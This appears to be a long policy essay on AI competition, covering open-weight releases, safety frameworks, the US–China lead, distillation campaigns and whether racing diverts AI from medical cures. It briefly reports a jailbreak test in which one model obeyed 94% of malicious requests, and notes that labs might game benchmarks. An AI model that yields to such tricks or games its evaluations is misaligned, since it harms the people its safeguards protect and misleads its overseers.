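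*Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier. If a company stopped improving its models, its customers would soon be using similar ones for the cost of electricity. The short lag also means that any dangerous ability at the frontier is likely to be widely available within a year.

### Open weights as a competitive weapon

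A leading developer naturally favors secrecy because it has an advantage to protect. A developer that is behind cannot charge much for its model, so it gives up little income by releasing the weights. In return, it can attract users and recruits, get programmers to build their tools around its model, and reduce what the leader can charge.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company little known outside the industry, released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 performed about as well on many tests as o1, OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model. DeepSeek published the weights under a licence that allows almost any use, along with a paper on how it trained the model to reason. Within a week, its chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day.

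OpenAI had released no open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Days after the fall in Nvidia's shares, Altman wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open models. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, the smaller of which could run on a good laptop. Altman said that without such a release, the world would mostly build on Chinese open models. He had other reasons too, but this was a fairly direct admission that a rival's openness had pushed OpenAI to release the models. The release was still limited, since OpenAI withheld the training data and kept its best models closed.

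On 1 October 2022, Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own hardware. He wanted to do so before the British company Stability AI or someone else did. He expected the release to discourage others from publishing similar models, and thought it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) reproduces the email from the evidence in Musk's lawsuit.

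*‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reproduces messages from the same year in which Sutskever complained that OpenAI was treating open source as a side show and not going far enough "to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, saw a chance to set standards among programmers, keep the lead and reduce competition. But she objected to rushing out a model just because Stability was about to release a similar one.

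These messages support the claim that rivalry produces openness, but they also show that OpenAI's leaders hoped a free model would leave them with fewer competitors. Users benefit from free weights whatever the motive, but only while the releases continue, and a company that opens a model to deny its rivals funding has less reason to open the next one once those rivals are gone. The threat from rivals was not enough by itself in this case, since OpenAI released no free model for almost three years.

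Meta quickly became less committed to openness. It released the weights of its Llama models from 2023, and in July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of open models. He wrote that Meta's business was not selling access to AI, so giving models away cost it little, and that he did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened, citing safety. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing the weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions.

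Meta was still behind when it closed its models, so its ambitions may explain the change better than the simple theory that laggards open their models and leaders close them. By then it was spending enormous sums to reach the frontier and had more to lose by giving the results away.

Competition also tends to produce only partial openness. Companies that release weights usually keep their training data private. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit and one of the most open developers, also publishes its data and code. Stanford HAI reports that the institute's OLMo 3.1 Think 32B model matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. In the same report, Stanford HAI describes the most capable models as the least transparent, so the leading developers have not adopted the openness of those behind them.

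### The race to the top

Some defenders of competition argue that it can also improve safety. A bank or hospital will pay more for a model that does not invent facts or leak records. If one developer becomes known for reliability, the others have to match it or lose customers and staff. Anthropic calls this a race to the top and has made it part of its strategy.

The best example for this argument is the safety framework, a document in which a developer says which dangerous abilities it will test for and what precautions it will take if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind the following May. This order fits the idea that companies adopt safety practices in response to competitors, but governments were also pressing for safety policies. Britain had asked leading companies to set out theirs before its international summit in November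 2023, so the later companies may have been responding to ministers as much as to Anthropic.

The argument is weaker for dangers that customers cannot judge, as Askell and colleagues pointed out. When customers rely on published test scores instead of their own experience, developers can train for the tests. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, warned Axios that laboratories might game benchmarks in this way to get around regulation.

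### Whether faster means better

The main objection to the case for competition is that faster progress is not necessarily beneficial. Aghion and colleagues counted patents, and Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching a given test score. Neither figure measures whether people are better off, or whether the effort went into the problems that matter most. Some of what a developer gains by overtaking a rival is profit the rival loses, and several companies may spend heavily to discover the same thing. Arrow himself expected private companies to do too little research, especially basic research, and to restrict the use of whatever they discovered. He wanted governments and other non-profit bodies to pay for more research.

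Defenders reply that low prices are a benefit in themselves, because they let students, small companies and poor countries use what only large companies could afford a year or two earlier. They add that users judge what is useful better than a monopolist or a ministry would. In June 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, investors and executives complained to Axios about case-by-case decisions with no clear rules.

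Supporters of competition also value it as a check on power. In February 2023 Altman wrote to Musk that OpenAI had helped ensure that neither Google nor anyone else was on course for "unilateral control over AGI". He was defending his own company, but the point doesn't depend on his sincerity. If AI becomes as powerful as its developers expect, a single company controlling it would be dangerous even if that company were careful and published everything.

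None of these replies addresses harm to bystanders. Arrow's model of an inventor and Aghion's model of neck-and-neck firms both leave it out, so neither can be used to judge whether faster innovation is worth a higher risk of catastrophe.

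## The case for staying ahead and guarding the lead

Some people who worry about catastrophe do not want developers to slow down, because they think somebody will build very powerful AI whatever any one company does. To them, it matters a great deal who builds it first. They want a careful developer, or a democratic state, to stay ahead, because the leader has time to spare for safety and more say over the rules. They also want the leader to keep its methods secret, because its lead will not last if rivals can copy them.

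*Racing to the Precipice* gives this argument some support, since the leader in its two-team example takes more care when it is further ahead. At full enmity, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%. But enmity matters as much as the lead, so if both double, the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster stays at 60%.

### Two reasons to want a lead

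Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why Anthropic, which he runs, then built the technology they feared. He thought the risk of disaster from AI depended on how developers trained and tested their models, so a company that did this well could lower the risk from the whole industry by setting an example.

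The race to the top works partly through hiring. When a candidate accepts a job because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that after a few of these conversations, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He offers no figures, but the mechanism is plausible because frontier developers compete hard for the same few researchers. He says any company can use this approach but it works better for the leader, and concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

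Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted a lead for a different reason. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that it would give the United States time to spare. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his claim that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead to work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) when AI began rapidly improving itself, and could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

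The two arguments call for different degrees of secrecy. The example Amodei wants Anthropic to set helps only if rivals can see and copy its safety work. The time Aschenbrenner wants to hold in reserve shrinks whenever a rival learns something that speeds up its work.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) applies the argument to countries. It describes two futures, both with AI powerful enough to transform economies and armies.

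In the first scenario, the US government tightens its controls on chips, stops Chinese companies from distilling American models and promotes American AI abroad. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that appear in the US in 2028. Democracies use that time to secure their computer systems and set the rules for AI. In the second, the government loosens its controls or leaves the gaps in them open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up for this by adopting AI faster in its economy and army and selling cheap systems to much of the world.

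Anthropic's main fear is automated repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch and arrest other people, and AI could do much of that work. The paper also cites Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software flaws on its own, as an example of why being first can matter. Anthropic released it in April 2026 to selected partners only, and the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American systems before anyone had fixed the flaws.

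Anthropic also agrees with critics of the race that close competition makes companies release models too soon and makes governments reluctant to regulate. It proposes to fix this with a bigger lead, whereas the critics want a slower race.

To show that it matters who leads, the paper compares safety practices. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When US government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This large difference concerns misuse, and is little evidence of which country's developers could keep control of a far more capable system.

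Anthropic has a commercial interest in its proposals, because they would hold back its competitors. Bauschard (2026) objects in *The Race to What?* that advocates of a lead rarely say what the lead is in. One country may have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and drones. The Mythos example largely answers this objection for hacking, because a model can do damage there without a factory. It is a weaker answer for Amodei's warning that China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies militarily, because the drones would first have to be built in large numbers.

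### How rivalry between states leads to secrecy

A rival state can close the gap by stealing what a developer knows. Aschenbrenner thought AI companies guarded their secrets about as well as ordinary start-ups, which was too weak to stop a foreign intelligence service. He thought the theft of weights would be most damaging once a model could do AI research by itself, but the theft of training methods was already a danger in 2024. He wanted companies to vet their staff, isolate their data centres from outside networks and accept the government's help with security. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024, alleging that he stole AI trade secrets and shared them with two Chinese companies.

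Competitors can distill a model without breaking into its developer's systems. Anthropic said that Chinese companies had 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach, so the copying is hard to tell from ordinary use. A developer can respond by checking customers' identities, hiding the model's reasoning or withholding its best model, though the last two also take something useful away from honest customers.

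Chips are the third concern, because training a model takes computing power, and so do the experiments that lead to better methods. US export controls therefore restrict sales of the most advanced chips, and the machines for making them, to China. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that China has ample energy and talent and "meaningfully lags only on compute".

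Export controls also give American companies a reason to hide their methods. Anthropic cites a study projecting that with tighter controls, the US would have about 11 times as much computing power for AI as China. If American developers also had methods that got three times as much out of each chip, their effective advantage would be about 33-fold. Publishing those methods would reduce it to about 11-fold.

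Chinese companies have found ways around the controls. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic also cites a press report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. This was possible because the law covered selling chips but not renting time on them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap by requiring licences for chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

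Geopolitical rivalry can also reduce secrecy between domestic competitors. Anthropic wants American companies to share technical information with one another and with the government about attempts to distil their models.

### How much distillation explains

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of systematically copying American models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* summarises the accusations:

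| Company | What the agencies say it did |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Ran organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok from late 2024 |
| Moonshot | From mid-2025, collected millions of Claude's and GPT's responses to build its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Extracted models' reasoning and training data, and tried to manipulate Anthropic's coding tool |
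| StepFun | Took reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies say companies send requests through resellers that conceal who is asking, and switch routes automatically when one closes. They also say DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of the data it obtained by distillation. They are cautious about the Chinese state's role, saying only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

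They even recommend that developers guard their lead by quietly altering the answers they give to suspected copiers. The Next Web points out that a customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to The Next Web. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. They are right that it is common, and American companies use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The American complaint is mainly about taking a competitor's outputs without permission and using false accounts to do it. Anthropic is asking Congress to clarify that such "distillation attacks" are illegal, which suggests existing law leaves some doubt.

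Accounts differ widely on how much distillation has helped China. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies call it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Dean Ball of OpenAI doubted that it could explain Kimi K3.

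The public evidence better supports the view that distillation is one factor among several. The number of requests a company made shows that it wanted the answers, but not how much they improved its model. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without them. Anthropic, which has a strong incentive to stress distillation, also credits Chinese developers' talent and their access to American chips. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects a year or more between major releases, twice the present gap, if it loses all its overseas computing power.

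The best way to keep a lead depends on how much distillation helps Chinese developers. If it is the main way they keep up, each better model an American company sells also improves its Chinese rivals' models, so developing faster does little to widen the gap and restricting access would do more. If chips and talent matter more, hiding a model's reasoning deprives customers of useful information and gains the developer little.

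### Whether a lead goes to safety or to speed

Aschenbrenner's argument holds only if the leader eventually uses its lead for safety. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in about August 2026, doubts that it will. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then wanted to be near the frontier without advancing it, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable.

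Zarkesh also says safety policies gave way to competitive pressure. Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. It also reversed a decision to end zero data retention, under which it keeps no record of how a business customer uses its models.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Zarkesh credits the company for recent sacrifices, including a delay in training its next model.

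The size of the lead is a harder problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei says that even an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. But according to Bauschard, he also says that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. Anthropic estimated in May that the lead was "at least several months", and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* gives a similar figure. So the US does not yet have the time Amodei wants. It would need the 12-to-24-month lead in Anthropic's better scenario, or an agreement under which China also slowed down.

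It is also unclear when a leader should stop saving its lead and start using it to slow down. Anthropic says in its policy paper that competition with China has no finish line. If so, slowing down will always carry some risk, and a leader can always find a reason to put it off.

### Distrust as a reason to race

Zarkesh mainly argues that Anthropic's strategy gives it a reason to think badly of its competitors. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that others can't be trusted to lead, so the more charitably it judged OpenAI, the harder it would be to defend its own speed. He says this affects individuals too, since people who took the job to do good find it painful to consider that they may be doing harm. He did not fully recognise his own motivated reasoning until he left.

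Zarkesh believes this distrust has made cooperation harder. In November OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and which frontier developers usually guard closely. He calls this "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone else would do the same, though he accepts that OpenAI may also expect to benefit if the industry bases its speed limits on that measure. He wants Amodei and Altman to talk more. Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026).

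Distrust of a rival can be justified even when there is a motive for it. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026) translates a passage in which Zarkesh himself says that Anthropic's suspicion of OpenAI has historical reasons. Amodei rejects the idea that the race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". But he makes a similar argument about China, whose companies he thinks would run risks that American companies are trying to prevent.

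Zarkesh's more important claim is that Anthropic has sped up everyone else by advancing the frontier, giving Chinese companies better models to distil, and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a careless developer working alone has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a careful developer with a 20% chance joins and is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk falls to 30%. But if the competition makes both hurry, and this adds 15 percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk is 45%, and the careful developer has made things worse. In this example, its joining reduces the overall risk only if hurrying adds less than 10 points. Nobody has measured how much risk the competition actually adds, and both Amodei and Zarkesh are judging it from experience.

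### Talk of a race

In a 2018 paper, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing yet, because it encourages haste, makes rivals look like enemies and can persuade them to start racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh later went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, concluding that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which can gain from lighter regulation or government support.

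The paper finds little public evidence that China is trying to build superintelligence first. It also notes that the US has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government determined to win the race would be unlikely to do. Brookings describes China's national programmes as aimed at using AI in factories, hospitals, research and government.

Anthropic responds that the competition is real, citing statements from both capitals, the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and chips, and the Chinese army's purchases of AI systems. This is good evidence of a contest for economic and military advantage, but much weaker evidence of the sprint to superintelligence that would justify taking large risks to get there first. The distillation campaigns don't prove there is such a sprint either, since a company can copy a competitor simply to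 sell a cheaper product. But a government racing in secret might look much the same from outside, so the lack of public evidence is not very reassuring.

### Whether racing serves the racer

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued in *Time* in 2023 that AI is not an arms race. Companies and governments can hurry even when it isn't in their interest. If nobody can control the resulting system, the side that builds it first hasn't won anything. But as in the stag hunt described earlier, restraint makes sense only if others are likely to show it too.

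*The Manhattan Trap*, a 2024 paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the case for racing contradicts itself. The main reason to race is the belief that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage over every other state. But if that is true, a rival about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack first. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort. Anthropic, by contrast, expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. Both could be right, because a lead may provoke an attack while the US is still building it but deter one once it exists.

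*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons to doubt that China would attack. China's leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop the American programme, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear-armed country would be extremely dangerous. But leaders who dismissed superintelligence would have little reason to make concessions to whoever was closest to building it. Another problem with an American monopoly, according to the paper, is that someone inside the United States could use it to take power there.

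### Safety research between rivals

No state gains if a rival loses control of its AI, so even enemies have reason to share ways of preventing it. During the Cold War the US told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recommends similar sharing for AI, which a race would make harder.

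Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts and argues that the talks are most likely to succeed when the US is far ahead. A leader could also publish its safety research while keeping everything else secret, although the two overlap. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product, so a company that fears Chinese competition has some reason to keep the method secret.

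The law professor Peter Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept an agreement to slow down that leaves it permanently in second place. That is a serious problem for a strategy meant to keep it there. A lead is useful in negotiations if the leader is willing to trade part of it away, but Anthropic's policy paper proposes only to extend it. Salib proposes that the US be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that binds both countries.

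## The case that racing steers AI away from its promised benefits

Some critics object to what AI companies build while they race, whereas advocates of a lead are mainly concerned with who builds powerful AI first. These critics say that executives justify the race by promising to cure diseases, then put much of their effort into chatbots, video apps and other products that keep them level with their rivals.

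### What the executives promised

The most detailed promise comes from Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that powerful AI would bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of its arrival. By powerful AI he meant millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can work alone for weeks. He expected it to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, prevent Alzheimer's, and perhaps cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more. He called all of this guesswork, and said it wouldn't be surprising if some rare cancers persisted.

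He was less guarded in November 2026, in a video for people thinking of buying shares in Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, quotes him saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". This timeline is no more ambitious than the one in the essay, where he imagined these advances arriving 7 to 12 years after 2024 if powerful AI came quickly. But "relics of the past" makes no exception for rare cancers, or for existing brain damage from Alzheimer's, which he had said in the essay might be very difficult to reverse.

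Hassabis told *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that the end of disease was within reach, perhaps in about a decade. That September, in an interview reported in Bloomberg's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025), he said he hoped to cut drug discovery to months in the next couple of years. That is a narrower goal, since a company that has discovered a drug still has to test it on patients.

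Altman's promise was the most tentative. He wrote in 2025 that "maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute", roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors, AI could work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on Earth. The passage appears in The New World's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down… OpenAI chief Sam Altman*.

### What critics see instead

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the industry, argued in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that companies use the prospect of AGI to shut down other arguments. If AI is about to solve humanity's worst problems, complaints about its energy use or the power of a few companies look petty. The institute wants people to judge AI by its record so far, which it considers poor.

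In *The AI Con*, also from 2025, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call "AI" a marketing term for a collection of different technologies. On that view, a program's success at predicting protein shapes is no evidence that a chatbot will cure diseases.

The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark expect much more from AI. Both belong to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre argues that systems combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy are the most dangerous, and that AI without that combination could provide most of the benefits people want. Tegmark calls such AI "tool AI". DeepMind's AlphaFold is a good example. It predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins extremely well but can do very little else, and it won Hassabis a share of the Nobel Prize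 in Chemistry.

In October 2025 the institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The preamble says that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, so someone could sign it and still want AI to cure cancer. Tegmark also signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared around the time of Anthropic's share sale. Its signatories accuse the company of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

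Hassabis gave these critics some of their best evidence. In an August 2025 Guardian interview (reprinted in Fanatical Futurist, 2025), he said of AI that if he'd had his way, "we would have left it in the lab for longer", done more work like AlphaFold and "maybe cured cancer". In June 2026 he said AI is arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

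Few people are better placed than Hassabis to know what DeepMind gave up. But he was expressing regret about a path the company didn't take, and nobody can tell how much closer to a cure that path would have led. He also hasn't abandoned it altogether, since he runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind's work.

Altman had to answer a similar complaint in autumn 2025, when OpenAI launched Sora, an app with a feed of short AI-generated videos. Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora* quotes a post on X in which he asks for "7 trillion dollars and 10GW to cure cancer" and, two weeks later, launches "AI slop videos". The post caricatured what Altman had written about curing cancer, which he had qualified with "maybe" and presented alongside tutoring as an alternative.

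He replied that OpenAI mostly needed capital to build AI "that can do science", and that almost all of its research effort went into AGI. The Independent reports that he also wanted the videos to make people smile. In a separate statement quoted by The Decoder, he had warned that AI video could end with everyone getting sucked into an "optimized junk feed".

His reply only partly answers the complaint, because research effort is not the same as computing power or engineers' time. OpenAI could devote nearly all its research to AGI and still use a large share of its chips to make videos.

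### How a race can favour the quicker project

Economists call the choice of which problems to work on the "direction of innovation". Aghion and colleagues measured how much research companies do, which is a separate matter.

Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, identify two reasons why firms choose research projects badly. Firms race to make easy but less valuable discoveries, and they prefer inventions whose value they can mostly keep. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, use the example of an epidemic to illustrate the first problem. If invented first, a vaccine is worth 10 and a drug is worth 6. Whichever comes second is worth half as much, because the first has already dealt with part of the problem. Inventing the vaccine first is therefore worth 13 in total, and inventing the drug first is worth 11.

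Suppose two firms each work on one project at a time, and whichever firm finishes a project first collects its full value. The drug is four times as quick to invent, so if the firms choose different projects, the drug is finished first 80% of the time. Both firms then work on the remaining project, and each is equally likely to finish it first. The table shows what a firm can expect to earn, ignoring any loss from delay.

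| | Rival starts on the vaccine | Rival starts on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Firm starts on the vaccine | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Firm starts on the drug | 7.1 | 5.5 |

The 7.1 comes from an 80% chance of earning 8.5 (6 for the drug and half of the 5 that the vaccine is then worth) and a 20% chance of earning 1.5. Each firm does better by starting on the drug, whatever its rival does, so both do. Each then expects 5.5 instead of 6.5, and society gets 11 instead of 13. A single company that owned both laboratories would start with the vaccine.

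Adding firms strengthens the pull towards quick projects, because each firm has a smaller chance of making the second discovery and so cares more about making the first. Bigger rewards attract more firms, so firms can turn towards quick projects just as their field becomes more valuable.

Bryan and colleagues also estimated the size of the problem in the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic, before governments began paying heavily for vaccines. Under the best allocation of research, 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines. But if firms had earned the full social value of their inventions, only about a tenth of that gap would have remained. Racing was therefore a small part of the problem, and most of it came from the difficulty of profiting from a vaccine.

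The example depends on the two inventions being partial substitutes, so it applies to AI only with some care. If the drug did not reduce the value of the vaccine, the total would be 16 in either order and racing to the drug would do no harm. A video app does not make a cure for cancer less valuable, so Sora does not fit the model directly. The model fits better if a chatbot that is fairly good at biology takes customers from a specialised system that would have been much better, and nobody finishes the specialised one. Products with nothing else in common can also compete for the same researchers and chips.

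*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) finds that competitors crowd into "hot" lines of research, which are those with the highest expected returns. A line can be hot because its problems are valuable, easy or both.

In one of their examples, two researchers have two periods to work on two problems, one worth 3 and the other worth 1. In one period, a researcher working alone has a 3/8 chance of solving a problem, and two working together on the same problem have a 1/2 chance. The best plan is to split up in the first period, which gives an expected total of about 2.55, compared with 2.50 if both start on the bigger problem. But if one researcher starts on the bigger problem, the other expects 1.25 from joining in and only 0.90 from the smaller one, so both start on the bigger problem.

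In that example, the researchers neglect the less valuable problem. If cures offered the highest returns, Hopenhayn and Squintani's model would predict that too many companies would chase them. The model supports the critics only if chatbots and coding tools offer the highest returns, because they are easier to build or make money sooner. The leading developers offer similar ranges of products, which suggests that this is at least partly true.

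The loss in the example is only about 2%. In a larger version of the model, where researchers cannot switch problems, the best allocation is worth up to 20% more than the competitive one, by a rough calculation. Hopenhayn and Squintani think the losses could be much larger when researchers can move from one problem to the next.

### When the wrong direction pays better

Companies can also develop the wrong technologies without a race. In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), the economist Daron Acemoglu describes an economy in which private companies can develop one or both of two technologies. They favour the one with the higher markup, meaning the gap between its price and its cost, and ignore effects on people who neither buy nor sell it. Acemoglu's rough estimates suggest the resulting distortions can be large.

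Suppose an entertainment app is worth 10 to its users, and its developer can collect 6 of that. A cheap way to prevent a disease is worth 30, but its developer can collect only 3. A company that wants profit will build the app regardless of how many rivals it has.

This weakens the claim that racing is to blame, but it also means slowing the race would not be enough to bring the cures. Arrow's proposal that governments and non-profits should pay for more research addresses the problem more directly, though the details are difficult. Bryan and Lemus argue that ordinary patents and prizes may fail because a good policy has to take account of inventions that companies could have made but didn't. According to an earlier summary of their paper, posted by Marginal Revolution (2017), these policies can even do worse than no policy.

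Bryan and colleagues prefer targeted subsidies, allowing rivals to do research jointly, and promising to buy an invention at a price based on the value expected of it beforehand. In the epidemic example, a government could offer a bonus of 2 for a vaccine that arrives before the drug. If both firms started on the vaccine, each would expect 7.5, compared with 7.1 from switching to the drug, so each would stay with the vaccine if it trusted the other to do the same. For a firm to prefer the vaccine even when its rival had chosen the drug, the bonus would have to exceed 6.

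Anthropic's founders accept much of Acemoglu's argument. In a letter to investors quoted in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026), they write that AI has unusually large effects on third parties, both good and bad. They concede that the ordinary profit motive conflicts somewhat with encouraging the good effects and preventing the bad ones.

### The developers' reply

Developers say that general AI is the way to find cures and that ordinary products pay for its development. Amodei's essay argues the first point. He regards AlphaFold as proof of what AI can do for biology, but calls it a narrow tool in a narrow domain. He wants a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs robots or people to carry them out, and invents new methods.

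Amodei reasons that more than half of progress in biology comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things. Very few people make these discoveries, and often the same people make several, which suggests that talent matters more than luck. Many discoveries could also have come earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Amodei thinks that many more brilliant researchers, human or artificial, could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

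This is a serious answer to Aguirre and Tegmark. AlphaFold solved a problem that people already knew was important, and researchers cannot use a specialised tool to discover that a bacterial defence might be useful for something else. But DeepMind built AlphaFold without a general model and before ChatGPT set off the present race. Specialised work may also be cheaper. When Isomorphic raised another $2.1 billion, Hassabis told Fortune that the company wanted more computing power, though not as much as "an AGI lab needs".

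The financial half of the reply is that research on this scale needs funding. Some former OpenAI employees argue in *OpenAI staff grapples with the company's social media push* that ChatGPT can serve the company's mission by funding research and spreading the technology widely. AlphaFold is a good precedent for this argument, because Google's advertising business paid for much of DeepMind's work. But Google could afford such research partly because its search business faced so little competition, which makes AlphaFold a weaker precedent for racing.

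Developers can also say that the benefits have begun. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) points to early uses in medicine, including the design of small proteins that bind to a chosen target. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so anyone who wishes companies had kept AI in the laboratory also has to consider the people who might die because of the delay.

### What would have to be true

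The reply succeeds only if medicine is held back mainly by a shortage of intelligence. Suppose a new treatment takes 12 years, 4 to discover and 8 to test. Making discovery ten times as fast saves only 3.6 years, because the tests still take 8. Amodei concedes that a cancer cure may take some minimum time that more intelligence can't reduce. But he argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines in nine months. If AI found drugs that worked so well that testing took a year, the 12 years would shrink to 1.4.

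Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, told reporters that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was impossible. Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, objects that cancer is more than one disease and that a quick cure for mental illness is fantasy. These are good reasons to doubt the ten-year timeline, but they weaken the case for general AI less, because that case would still be good if the cures took 25 years.

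The benefits of general AI over specialised tools also have to justify its extra danger. If it cured cancer ten years sooner, it would save roughly 100 million lives. An additional 1.25% risk of killing all eight billion people would cause as many deaths on average. Curing other diseases as well would justify a higher risk, but Amodei has put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. His essay describes what happens "if everything goes right", so it doesn't show whether the benefits justify the risk.

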